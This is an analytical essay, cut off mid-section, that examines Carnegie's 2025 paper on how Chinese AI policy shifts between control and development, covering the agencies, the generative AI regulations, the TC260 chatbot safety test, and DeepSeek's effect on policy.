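# Carnegie's 2025 account of Chinese AI policy between control and development

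## What the paper argues and who makes Chinese AI policy

China's government both promotes and restricts artificial intelligence (AI). In 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, adopted a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Since 2021 regulators have issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and video, and chatbots. The balance between promotion and restriction has shifted several times. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan explain those shifts in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, published on 17 July 2025 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington.

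Singer and Sheehan want to help governments, companies and civil society groups anticipate what Beijing will do next. They split the years since 2017 into four eras, and for each they give the main policies, the leading agency, a few economic indicators and the key events. They draw on official documents, economic statistics, press reports and earlier research, including some of their own.

Singer and Sheehan examine two aims of Chinese AI policy. The first is control, which means keeping AI, its output and its makers within limits that the Communist Party sets, chiefly limits on information. The second is development, which means speeding the building and use of AI for economic growth and national strength. They usually call the second aim "growth".

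### The two drivers and the four eras

Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese AI policy shifts between control and development depending on how confident leaders are in China's AI relative to America's and on the state of the economy. Leaders loosen the rules and use AI to support growth when they think China is technologically weak and the economy is doing badly, and they tighten control when they think China is technologically strong and the economy is doing well.

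The reasoning behind the rule is that leaders expect strict regulation to do little harm to the technology when they believe Chinese companies have caught up. When they see a growing economy, they expect it to absorb the damage a crackdown does to business. Sheehan had named both conditions two years earlier, while Chinese officials were still debating their rules for chatbots. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) listed China's global standing in AI and its medium-term growth prospects among the factors shaping the response.

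| Era | Dates | Lead agency | Leaders' confidence in China's AI | Economy | Direction of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go | 2017 to early 2020 | Ministry of Science and Technology | Low: China is catching up | Good: steady growth | Development |
| Crackdown | 2020 to late 2022 | Cyberspace Administration of China | High | Good, after a dip in 2020 | Control |
| Catch-Up | Late 2022 to early 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China, with the National Development and Reform Commission | Low | Poor | Development |
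| Crossroads | From early 2025 | Undecided | High | Poor | Open |

Singer and Sheehan write that in 2025 the two drivers, confidence and the economy, moved in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. Their own description of the Go-Go Era fits that claim badly, because leaders then saw China as behind while the economy grew steadily. Policy in that era favoured development. Confidence alone predicts the direction of policy in all three completed eras, while the economy predicts it in only two. If confidence decides policy, the Crossroads Era should bring control, however weak the economy is.

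One could reply that growth was steady rather than rising, so the drivers had not yet "moved" apart. Singer and Sheehan also concede that the technology was new in 2017 and had no regulatory frameworks yet, so some of the early permissiveness may have had little to do with either driver. In any case, three eras are too few to separate the effects of two causes.

Another weakness is that no statistic measures Chinese leaders' confidence in their country's AI, so Singer and Sheehan infer it from the standing of Chinese companies and from official conduct. In early 2025, for example, officials invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and promised new AI laws and policies. Treating that promise as evidence of confidence is partly circular, because Singer and Sheehan also use confidence to explain new rules.

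### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the open question

Singer and Sheehan place the turn toward development after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A month earlier, the US government had restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training large language models, the systems behind such chatbots. According to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a study from DigiChina at Stanford University, Chinese commentators pointed out that the government had launched its AI plan five years earlier and asked why the breakthroughs were happening elsewhere. Singer and Sheehan see this as the moment when confidence fell, with the economy already in trouble.

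DeepSeek restored that confidence. The Chinese startup, which has ties to the hedge fund High-Flyer, was little known until it released its R1 model in early 2025. R1 performed about as well as the most advanced American models. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, writes that narratives of American AI leadership collapsed. Singer and Sheehan write more cautiously that, from the party's perspective, R1 seemed to show that China had largely closed the gap ChatGPT had opened.

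R1 also mattered for the economic side of their argument. Training a separate frontier model in every province would cost far too much, but R1 is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. A local government or a hospital can then build its own applications on a cheap and capable model. Singer and Sheehan therefore think that such models could ease the economic constraint on spreading AI, although they also expect high computing costs and limited access to chips to hinder that spread.

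R1's success thus reopened the question of control versus development, which ChatGPT had settled for two years. Leaders had regained the confidence that used to precede tighter control, but the economy was still weak, a condition that used to precede loosening. Singer and Sheehan do not forecast which policy will prevail. They see early hints of renewed control alongside a push to spread AI through the economy, and they expected the months after July 2025 to give a first indication. The closest they come to a prediction is that Beijing may feel better placed to impose more control if the economy improves. They add that rising geopolitical tension or worries about domestic stability could also shift the balance. Neither is one of the two drivers in their rule, so the rule is incomplete even by their own account.

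### The agencies

Several bodies make Chinese AI policy, and they want different things, though Singer and Sheehan often write of "China" or "Beijing" as a single decision-maker.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator and the main author of the binding AI rules. Its first concern is online content, specifically what news and opinion reach the public and what chatbots may answer. Brussee (2026), in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*, describes the CAC as in effect a party institution under the Central Propaganda Department that uses a second, state identity to issue and enforce regulations. The CAC also has direct access to the top leadership. Sheehan's 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, explains that it serves as the office of a party commission that Xi Jinping once chaired and that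 Cai Qi, his chief of staff, now chairs.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency, with considerable power over funding. It prioritizes growth and wants regulators to consider how new rules will affect business. Before 2023, its main role in AI policy was building computing infrastructure. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT's release, top leaders apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. They never announced this, and Sheehan cannot say how the coordination works or how effective it is. The one visible sign is that since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed second, directly after the CAC, among the signatories of key regulations. In the Chinese bureaucracy, the order of signatures indicates influence. The NDRC also leads AI+, the national campaign to spread AI through industry, services and government.

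The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research and long-range planning. It probably wrote most of the 2017 plan, and it led the plan's implementation. In 2023 a reorganisation made it the office of a new party commission on science and technology. It now advises the leadership and funds large national projects, but its influence on domestic AI regulation is mostly indirect. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules, co-signs them, and supervises an influential think tank.

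Sheehan also observes that almost all the AI regulations have come from the CAC, the NDRC and the ministries, while the big development plans of 2017 and 2025 came from the State Council above them. Control and development therefore have partly separate channels. This bears on the theory of eras, because officials can step up both in the same year, and a new development plan doesn't prove that the regulators have relaxed.

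Xi seems to have stayed out of the details. Sheehan noted in 2023 that state media had not described Xi as directing the AI regulations, though they often do so in other fields, and that the regulations lacked the uncompromising tone typical of his interventions. Xi sets the general direction and can block what he dislikes. Within those limits, officials, scholars, journalists and company lobbyists argue over the content. The leadership's mood must therefore affect regulations largely through indirect routes, such as the decision to give the NDRC a say.

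### From draft to technical standard

A regulation usually starts with a public problem or a new technology that worries the party. Scholars and think tanks propose remedies, and state media may signal that the issue has become a priority. Once the party's Central Committee approves the issue for regulation, the CAC writes a draft, often with help from experts attached to other ministries.

The CAC then publishes the draft under its own name and invites comments. State Council rules require a 30-day comment period for regulations of this kind. Companies and citizens can comment by email, by letter or through a Ministry of Justice portal. Brussee describes a one-way process in which the CAC does not publish the comments and usually holds only one round. Officials also hold closed meetings with selected companies and experts.

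After revising the text, the CAC brings in other agencies as co-signatories, which gives them a stake in the rule and helps with enforcement. The time from draft to signature varies. According to Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, the first AI rule, on recommendation algorithms, took four months, from August to December 2021. The second, on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated media, took ten months, from January to November 2022. The Interim Measures, which regulate generative AI services offered to the public, took three months, from April to July 2023.

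Scholars had generally assumed that drafts change little once they are public. Brussee tested this by comparing the draft and final versions of 25 CAC documents from 2014 to 2023. One measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both, so 1 means an identical vocabulary. The median was 0.78 on subjects where the CAC probably had firm views, such as censorship and critical infrastructure. It was 0.53 on subjects where the CAC probably did not, such as consumer protection, which indicates much heavier rewriting. Texts also tended to change more when more agencies signed them, though that correlation was modest until Brussee removed one outlier. Public controversy over a topic made no clear difference.

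Only one of the 25 documents changed more than the Interim Measures, which seven agencies signed. Brussee's explanation overlaps with Singer and Sheehan's but places the cause at a lower level. Brussee argues that falling behind the United States had itself become a security risk, and that companies and other agencies could press that point. In this account, the CAC gave way on some requirements while keeping security as its first priority. However, the sample is small, and closed-door bargaining during the same weeks may account for some of the changes.

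The final text of a regulation is often too vague for a company to follow, so technical standards supply the detail. TC260, a committee under the CAC, writes these standards. In February 2024 it issued a document to support the Interim Measures, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The document sets out the safety assessment that providers must carry out. They submit the results when they complete the registration that the CAC requires for such services.

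TC260 then turned the document into a full national standard. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes, the standard was open for public consultation from May to July 2024, was adopted in April 2025 and took effect in November 2025, more than two years after the regulation. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, finds it unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts in an industry where companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

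These delays make it harder to match policies with eras. The party's worry about deepfakes dates from 2017 to 2019, during the Go-Go Era. The resulting rule on deep synthesis was signed five days before ChatGPT appeared and took effect in January 2023, after the Catch-Up Era had begun by Singer and Sheehan's dates. Similarly, the April 2025 standard could look like a sign of new control after DeepSeek's success, but TC260 had released it for comment about eight months before R1 came out.

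## From the 2017 plan to the softened generative AI rules, 2017 to 2024

The 2017 plan mostly redirected money the state was already spending. Chinese governments had been setting up venture capital funds since 2005, and between 2013 and 2018 they added an average of 238 a year. The plan steered these funds toward AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, provinces and cities then competed for companies and researchers with subsidies and research parks. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI startups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, when the United States had 38 percent. The plan came out only in July 2017, so it cannot explain the whole jump. The economy was growing by about 6.5 percent a year at the time.

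The party was already restraining algorithms during the Go-Go Era, which Singer and Sheehan describe as a time of minimal regulation. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) recounts that Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, a ByteDance news app that used an algorithm to choose stories, in April 2018 for circulating inappropriate content. The CAC also issued rules on security assessments in 2017 and 2018. The 2018 rules cover internet services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity", meaning roughly those that could sway opinion or help people organise. The CAC has since used the same test to decide which AI services must register, so one of its main tools of control dates from the Go-Go Era.

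The crackdown on technology companies began in November 2020, when financial regulators published draft limits on online lending. A day later, the authorities suspended the stock market listing of Ant Group, the world's largest financial technology company. They later fined the e-commerce company Alibaba $2.8 billion and opened a cybersecurity investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi. According to Zhang, the campaign cut the market value of Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion.

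Singer and Sheehan argue that leaders thought China's economy and technology were strong enough to withstand the campaign. Growth rebounded to 8.4 percent in 2021, and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. The timing only loosely fits the economic part of this argument. The campaign began in a year of 2.3 percent growth, lower than the 3.1 percent in 2022 that Singer and Sheehan treat as a reason for loosening. Leaders may have been expecting a recovery from the first pandemic lockdowns.

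### Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes

During the crackdown, the CAC wrote China's first two binding rules on AI. The rule on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, covers news and video feeds, online prices and delivery workers' schedules. Sheehan traces it to a 2017 party backlash against ByteDance's apps, whose personalised feeds threatened the party's power to set the public agenda. Platforms must now manually adjust their lists of trending topics to reflect government priorities.

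Other provisions protect consumers and workers. Users may switch off recommendations, delete the tags platforms use to profile them, and ask for an explanation when an algorithm greatly affects their interests. The rule also bars excessive price discrimination and gives some protection to workers scheduled by algorithms. Platforms did add an option to switch off recommendations, but Singer and Sheehan consider many other provisions too vague to enforce, such as the duty to "actively transmit positive energy".

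The rule also created the algorithm registry, an online database that later rules have reused. According to the Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a provider whose algorithm could influence public opinion must file its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a report assessing the algorithm's security within ten working days of launch. The CAC then publishes a short version of the filing. Some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm in it. Sheehan writes that when CAC officials first met companies to discuss these filings, the officials understood so little of the technical detail that company staff resorted to explaining it with metaphors.

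The deep synthesis rule, in force since January 2023, covers text, images, audio and video that an algorithm generates or alters. Providers must put a conspicuous label on content that might mislead the public, check users' real names, and prompt users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. They must also file with the algorithm registry. The CAC and two ministries signed the rule just before ChatGPT appeared. The economy was already weak then, which suggests that a slump alone did not make the CAC hold back.

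### The generative AI draft and the final text

By the end of 2022, both of Singer and Sheehan's drivers pointed toward loosening. Growth had fallen to 3.1 percent, and property investment had dropped 10 percent. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Growth recovered to 5.4 percent in 2023, but consumers remained gloomy and foreign investment turned negative.

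The CAC nevertheless published a very strict draft on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The deep synthesis rule already covered most of the technology, but Sheehan explains that officials found it insufficient because its drafters had deepfakes in mind. Labeling helps with fake videos but does less to address the problems of a chatbot that can write about anything.

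The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI to serve the mainland public | Services to the mainland public, with an explicit exemption for research, development and internal use |
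| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to increase them |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Political content | Output must reflect core socialist values | Providers and users must uphold core socialist values |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model, report to the authorities |
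| Security assessment and registration | All services to the public | Only services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |
| Fines set by the rule itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Foreign services | No specific provision | Authorities may block those that break the rules |
| Signatories | CAC alone | CAC and six other agencies |

The provisions on accuracy changed most. Under the draft, a chatbot's answer that gave the wrong year for the opening of a bridge would have broken the rules, because all output had to be true. The provider was responsible as the producer of the content. It had to filter out the error and had three months to prevent a recurrence, by retraining the model or in some other way. If it refused, it faced a fine and the suspension of its service. Under the final text, the provider complies if it has taken effective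 measures to make its answers more accurate, even if the chatbot still gets the year wrong. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this as a move from judging outcomes to judging conduct.

The CAC gave up very little on political content. Both the draft and the final rules forbid a chatbot from producing a call for separatism, for example. The final rules drop the three-month deadline for correcting the model, but providers must still correct it, and they must now also report the incident to the authorities.

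The change in scope was smaller than it looks in English. DigiChina's translation of the draft appears to cover all research and development, even if the public never uses the result. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, call that reading misleading because the Chinese draft applied only when someone also offered a service to the public. The exemption in the final text therefore confirmed a limit that was probably there from the start, but it still gave companies certainty that they could build a model, test it and use it internally without registering it.

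The CAC gave up little in some of its other concessions. *Key Takeaways from China’s Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*, on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, notes that the final text dropped the requirement for providers to check users' real names, but the deep synthesis rule still imposed it. A fine of 100,000 yuan would hardly have troubled a large technology company. Narrowing the duty to register mattered more, especially to small companies whose products have nothing to do with news or opinion.

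### The safety test

A duty to take "effective measures" does not tell a company when it has done enough. The TC260 document of February 2024 supplies the numbers. In CSET's translation, it lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other illegal content, such as incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. The remaining fourteen include copyright infringement, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A company tests its model in four steps:

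1. It writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each political or discriminatory risk. It updates the bank every month.
2. It draws at least 1,000 of these questions and checks the model's answers. At least 90 percent must be free of every listed risk. The company does this with human reviewers, with keyword matching and with a classification model, and must reach 90 percent each time.
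3. It draws at least 300 questions from a separate bank of questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of them.
4. It draws at least 300 questions from a bank of questions that the model should answer. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent.

The fourth step prevents a company from passing by having its chatbot refuse all political questions. The test questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, and the chatbot must answer nearly all of them. The pass marks are binding, but the size of each question bank is formally a recommendation.

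The document also bars companies from using a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". Companies must check at least 4,000 samples of their training data by hand, and 96 percent of those must be clean. Anyone who builds a service on another company's model must choose one that the authorities have registered. If a user enters forbidden content three times in a row, or five times in a day, the provider must take measures such as suspending the service.

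A company can run the test itself or hire an outside assessor, and senior managers sign the report. Singer and Sheehan add that specialised CAC teams audit how models respond to politically sensitive questions.

The test is lenient compared with the April draft, since a model can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 deliberately awkward questions and still pass. The obvious reason is that Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business, SenseTime, Huawei's cloud business and the startup Zhipu AI helped draft the document. The national standard that replaced it in 2025 kept the 90 percent pass mark, as CSET's translation shows.

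Compliance was still burdensome. *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, reports that when Zhipu applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the burden of half a dozen or more AI regulations. Zhipu also said it could not be sure that regulators would always find it compliant.

### Registration by the numbers

Registration for recommendation algorithms was a notice that a company sent after launch. The Interim Measures refer to that procedure, but in practice the CAC runs a second one for generative AI. According to the Guangzhou government guide, the company applies to the provincial office of the CAC, which passes the application to the national level. The CAC then publishes a number for each service that succeeds. Zhang calls this a licence and writes that no other country required one for launching such services.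 A company that only connects its product to a registered model goes through a separate local registration.

Singer and Sheehan count 64 registered generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. They read the increase as a sign that the CAC had grown confident about controlling chatbots. Their figures match the CAC's notice. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives a total of 302 at the end of 2024, including 238 added that year. It also reports 105 local registrations, which Singer and Sheehan leave out.

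However, comparing the totals for the two years is misleading, because the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and the first figure covers only four and a half months. Registrations averaged about 14 a month in 2023 and 20 a month in 2024, an increase of roughly 40 percent, although the raw total almost quadrupled. Most of the acceleration came late in 2024. Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, cites a CAC report that puts the total at 188 by August 2024, which leaves 114 for the last months of the year.

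Even the corrected rate is a poor measure of the CAC's confidence. More companies had chatbots to register in 2024, and from February they knew which test they had to pass. Without figures for rejected applications, it is unclear whether the CAC became more willing to approve chatbots or received more good applications.

### Why the rules softened

The April 2023 draft doesn't fit the theory of eras well, since the CAC proposed its toughest rule when China was behind and the economy was weak. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that regulators "initially followed their established control-focused playbook". That makes the agency's habits a separate cause, because it responded to ChatGPT with tools it already had. Zhang counts more than 30 Chinese regulations on online content and finds the same security assessment in one CAC rule after another from 2017 on.

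Companies and scholars then objected. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot Ernie Bot a month before the draft, lobbied quietly for changes, while scholars held roundtables and published alternative wording. Sun and Zeng also list Xiaomi, SenseTime, three other AI companies, and research institutes close to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology among those whose views seem to have mattered. According to the New York Times article in The Star, one reason for the alarm was that the draft's training data requirements would have set Chinese developers back by months, because their models had been trained on foreign sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia.

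Particular changes can rarely be matched with particular requests, but the duty to register is an exception. Before the final text came out, Sun and Zeng reported that a group of seven Chinese scholars had proposed limiting security assessments to services that could really sway public opinion, and the CAC adopted exactly that limit.

Other agencies gained influence too. The NDRC signed the rules, having signed neither of the two earlier ones, and it tried to turn its concern for business into a formal check on new regulations. Its signature is better evidence of its influence than its second place among the signatories, which may mean less than Singer and Sheehan suppose. The other ministries on the list appear in the same order on a 2021 policy document about algorithms, so the list probably follows a fixed order of precedence.

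Comments on the draft closed on 10 May 2023, and the order printed with the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) records that the CAC's leadership approved the measures on 23 May. The other six agencies had agreed by 10 July. It is unclear whether they won further changes in between. If they did not, the CAC made most of its concessions within two weeks of the comments closing, before youth unemployment reached a record in June.

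Two other explanations don't depend on either driver. No developer could have guaranteed that every chatbot answer was true, so the CAC would have had to relax that requirement or leave it unenforced, whatever the state of the economy. Singer and Sheehan themselves suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media, since a chatbot's mistake about Taiwan or Tiananmen misinforms one user, while a viral post can reach millions.

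Zhang offers a fuller rival account based on the state's own interests. The Chinese government makes AI policy, but it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, notably facial recognition. Zhang argues that this gives it little reason to regulate the industry strictly. The exception was information, where the party sees a threat to its rule. AI's other harms, such as job losses and discrimination, had not yet threatened political stability. Zhang summarizes the result as "strict information control juxtaposed with industry-friendly regulation".

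On this view, the Interim Measures were also a message to investors. The crackdown had frightened them, and officials' encouraging speeches did little to reassure them while the CAC kept issuing restrictions. Zhang argues that a regulation agreed on by seven agencies was more credible, although the word "interim" weakened the promise. Zhang points to a similar earlier case, the 2017 draft of China's e-commerce law. It contained eight detailed provisions on data protection, and legislators removed most of them after lobbying by technology companies. That happened well before ChatGPT, so a loss of confidence in Chinese AI cannot have been the reason.

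Zhang's account overlaps with Singer and Sheehan's, since both mention the slump of 2023 and the rivalry with the United States. It better explains why the CAC relaxed the provisions on accuracy but kept those on political content, a split that a single scale from control to development cannot easily capture. It explains the crackdown less well, because the state already had large interests in technology companies in 2020. Zhang attributes the severity of that campaign to how Chinese officials respond to signals from above: once the first two draft rules showed what the leadership wanted, regulators in other fields rushed to join. In addition, the campaign's best-known targets were consumer platforms, while the facial recognition companies that sold to the state continued to thrive.

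In Singer and Sheehan's account, renewed confidence and a healthier economy would end the leniency. Zhang instead expected the government to act decisively once AI caused clear and present harm, and feared that by then it might be too late to reverse the damage.

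## DeepSeek's breakthrough and the mixed signals of early 2025

In June 2023, a month before the CAC issued the Interim Measures, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that outsiders overrated Chinese AI. They were responding to American executives who had warned that American regulation would help China. They wrote that Chinese large language models trailed foreign ones by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them that the gap with the United States was at least two or three years. In their survey of Chinese models, they found 17 that used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three built with Chinese chips.

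They expected censorship to make matters worse. Developers had only crude ways to steer a chatbot, so keeping it away from forbidden subjects also made it less useful. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. The three singled out the April 2023 draft regulation, which demanded truthful training data and output, and called the party's approach "so heavy-handed that it could prove a real impediment". But they also wrote that carefully designed rules need not obstruct innovation and that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner".

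Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gave a similar account in an interview the same month. *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (Ding, 2023) put the delay at one and a half to two years, the time Chinese labs had needed to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Ding correctly predicted that the CAC would soften its draft, but expected the duty to censor to remain and thought it might push companies away from public chatbots and toward business products.

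Marianne Lu, a Stanford undergraduate, expected shortages of advanced chips and top researchers to hold China back more than censorship would. Lu's article in the South China Morning Post, *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, appeared after the CAC had softened the rules. Lu pointed out that the rules did not apply to industrial models, such as one Huawei had built for coal mines, and reported that employees of Chinese technology companies did not find the rules particularly onerous.

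DeepSeek released R1 nineteen months after the Foreign Affairs article. Other Chinese labs were also topping leaderboards by then, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Toner, Xiao and Ding may well have measured the gap correctly in 2023, but it closed much faster than they led readers to expect. Their warning about the April draft remains untested, because the CAC dropped its harshest demands. Their warning about censorship held up less well, because Chinese companies caught up while still having to pass the CAC's political tests.

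### How China caught up under heavy regulation

*Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) appeared in June 2026, the day after President Donald Trump signed an order creating voluntary government tests for powerful new models. Trump had cancelled an earlier version, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. Sheehan replied that China had largely caught up during the same four years in which it had the world's most burdensome AI regulations.

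The rules made some companies wait months for regulators to approve their models and led others to switch from generative AI to industrial applications, much as Ding had expected. But Sheehan argues policy matters far less than capital, research talent and computing power. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers and equipment to build on a large scale.

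Sheehan also credits the way China regulated, which officials call "small, fast, flexible". Regulators wrote narrow rules on particular problems, reused tools from earlier rules, and left many details to technical standards that companies helped write. Years of meetings with companies taught regulators how the technology worked, which made enforcement more reasonable. Sheehan cautions that regulation did not cause China's success and that Washington should not simply copy Beijing.

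This explanation is only partly convincing. Of Sheehan's three fundamentals, only talent clearly favoured China. Sheehan writes that American companies have far more capital and computing power, and that these helped them regain some of their lead in the year before June 2026. It is unclear how Chinese companies closed the gap with less of both, although Sheehan notes that their models were more efficient. No one can observe how Chinese companies would have done under lighter rules, either.

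If Sheehan is right, though, part of the reasoning behind the two drivers is weaker. Chinese companies caught up under rules that were still strict by international standards. Leaders who conclude that companies can catch up under such rules would have less reason to loosen control the next time China falls behind.

### The push to spread AI

Many of the developments that the Carnegie Endowment paper cites for the Crossroads Era started before R1's release in January 2025.

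| Development | Aim | First public sign | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI+ | Development | March 2024 | Renewed in March 2025 |
| Officials' use of DeepSeek | Development | February 2025 | Spread during spring 2025 |
| Digital IDs | Control | Draft in July 2024 | In force in July 2025 |
| Labelling rules | Control | Draft in September 2024 | Final text in March 2025 |
| Travel advice to AI researchers | Control | A founder's cancelled trip in 2024 | Press report in February 2025 |
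| Screening of DeepSeek's investors | Control | Press report in March 2025 | None by July 2025 |
| Companies' safety commitments | Frontier safety | December 2024 | None by July 2025 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Frontier safety | Speech in September 2024 | Launch in February 2025 |

The government announced AI+ in March 2024, in its annual work report to the legislature, as the state newspaper article *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (Global Times, 2024) shows. Singer and Sheehan trace it to an economic policy conference nine months later. The next annual report promised to advance the campaign and support wide use of large models, according to Xinhua's *China evolving into AI 'super market' driven by scale, innovation* (2025). In July 2025 AI+ was still a slogan, or a "policy meme" as Singer and Sheehan call it, without a detailed plan or assigned duties for each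 ministry. Provinces nevertheless set their own targets. Liaoning, in the northeast, wanted an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

The rush to use DeepSeek, by contrast, was a direct response to the company's success. In February 2025 party officials in the southern city of Laibin were told to use AI in analysis and decision-making, and nearby Foshan connected DeepSeek to its online government services. According to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025), officials had never before heard such a call to use a specific model. A map in the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* shows deployments in provinces and cities across the country. Hospitals and hotel groups also adopted it, and officials used it to help find missing people.

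Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025) explains that state bodies had held back because the best models were either foreign or closed, which made them risky or expensive to use. An open-weight Chinese model removed both obstacles. Ding had said in 2023 that Chinese companies could not yet benefit from the faster spread that open-source methods allow, so DeepSeek overturned that part of the earlier view as well.

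It was unclear how much economic value this produced. Singer and Sheehan attribute some of the enthusiasm to local officials who wanted to attract investment and look competent, as their predecessors had after the 2017 plan. Private investors were warier, and venture capital funding for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. State firms and local governments took the lead despite billions of dollars of debt, and many AI applications had yet to turn a profit. The United States also tightened its limits on Nvidia's H20 chip, and one press report suggested that a chip shortage might delay DeepSeek's next model.

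### Signs of tighter control

Some of the most striking evidence of control concerns DeepSeek and comes from a single press report, The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (Osawa and Liu, 2025). The report relies on five anonymous people. Two said that the government of Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company has its headquarters, had begun to screen investors before they could meet the company's leaders. The other three said that DeepSeek's executives had restricted some researchers' travel abroad.

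Singer and Sheehan also cite the same report for the claims that some employees surrendered their passports and that the authorities told headhunters to leave DeepSeek's staff alone. They present all of this as government oversight, but the three people who described the travel ban attributed it to the company. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, it is unclear whether the company or the authorities imposed the passport rule. If DeepSeek acted on its own to protect its secrets, the rule is poor evidence of a change in policy.

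The travel advice to other AI researchers also comes from one report, in the Wall Street Journal. Timsina (2025) summarised it for Reuters in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* and got no immediate comment from the Chinese government. According to the Journal, the authorities told leading researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States for fear that travellers might reveal secrets or that Washington might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Anyone who went anyway had to report their plans and brief officials on their return. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) later reported that some private-sector researchers needed official approval to go abroad, which makes the Journal's account more credible.

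These restrictions count as control because they limit what AI developers may do. But they appear intended to protect Chinese technology, which also serves development, and a government could want that protection whether it felt ahead or behind. They are therefore weaker evidence than Singer and Sheehan suggest of the old pattern, in which confidence led to tighter rules on content.

The labelling rules are much better documented. They require a visible notice on AI-generated content where people might see or hear it, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025) lists the CAC and three other agencies as the issuers. Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024) shows that the CAC published the draft four months before R1, and Trivium China's *CAC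 finalizes AI labeling rules* (2025) found very little change in the final text, so DeepSeek's success can't have prompted the rules. At most, it gave leaders one less reason to weaken them, and labels burden developers far less than the accuracy guarantees the CAC had demanded in 2023.

Digital IDs, which let people prove who they are online through a state service, have a similar history. Singer and Sheehan point out that companies then see less personal data while the government collects more. The CAC opened consultation on the system six months before R1's release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration's Measures for Administration of National Network Identity Authentication Public Services*. Registration is officially voluntary, but experts quoted in Caixin Global's *China stresses soon-to-launch national digital ID will be voluntary* (2025) feared that it would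 become compulsory in practice. The system covers internet services in general, so it is better evidence of the state's interest in collecting data than of its AI policy.

### Concern about frontier safety

Frontier safety means preventing the most capable AI models from causing catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Chinese regulators had mostly used "AI safety" to mean controlling content. Singer and Sheehan saw signs in early 2025 that catastrophic risks were gaining attention.

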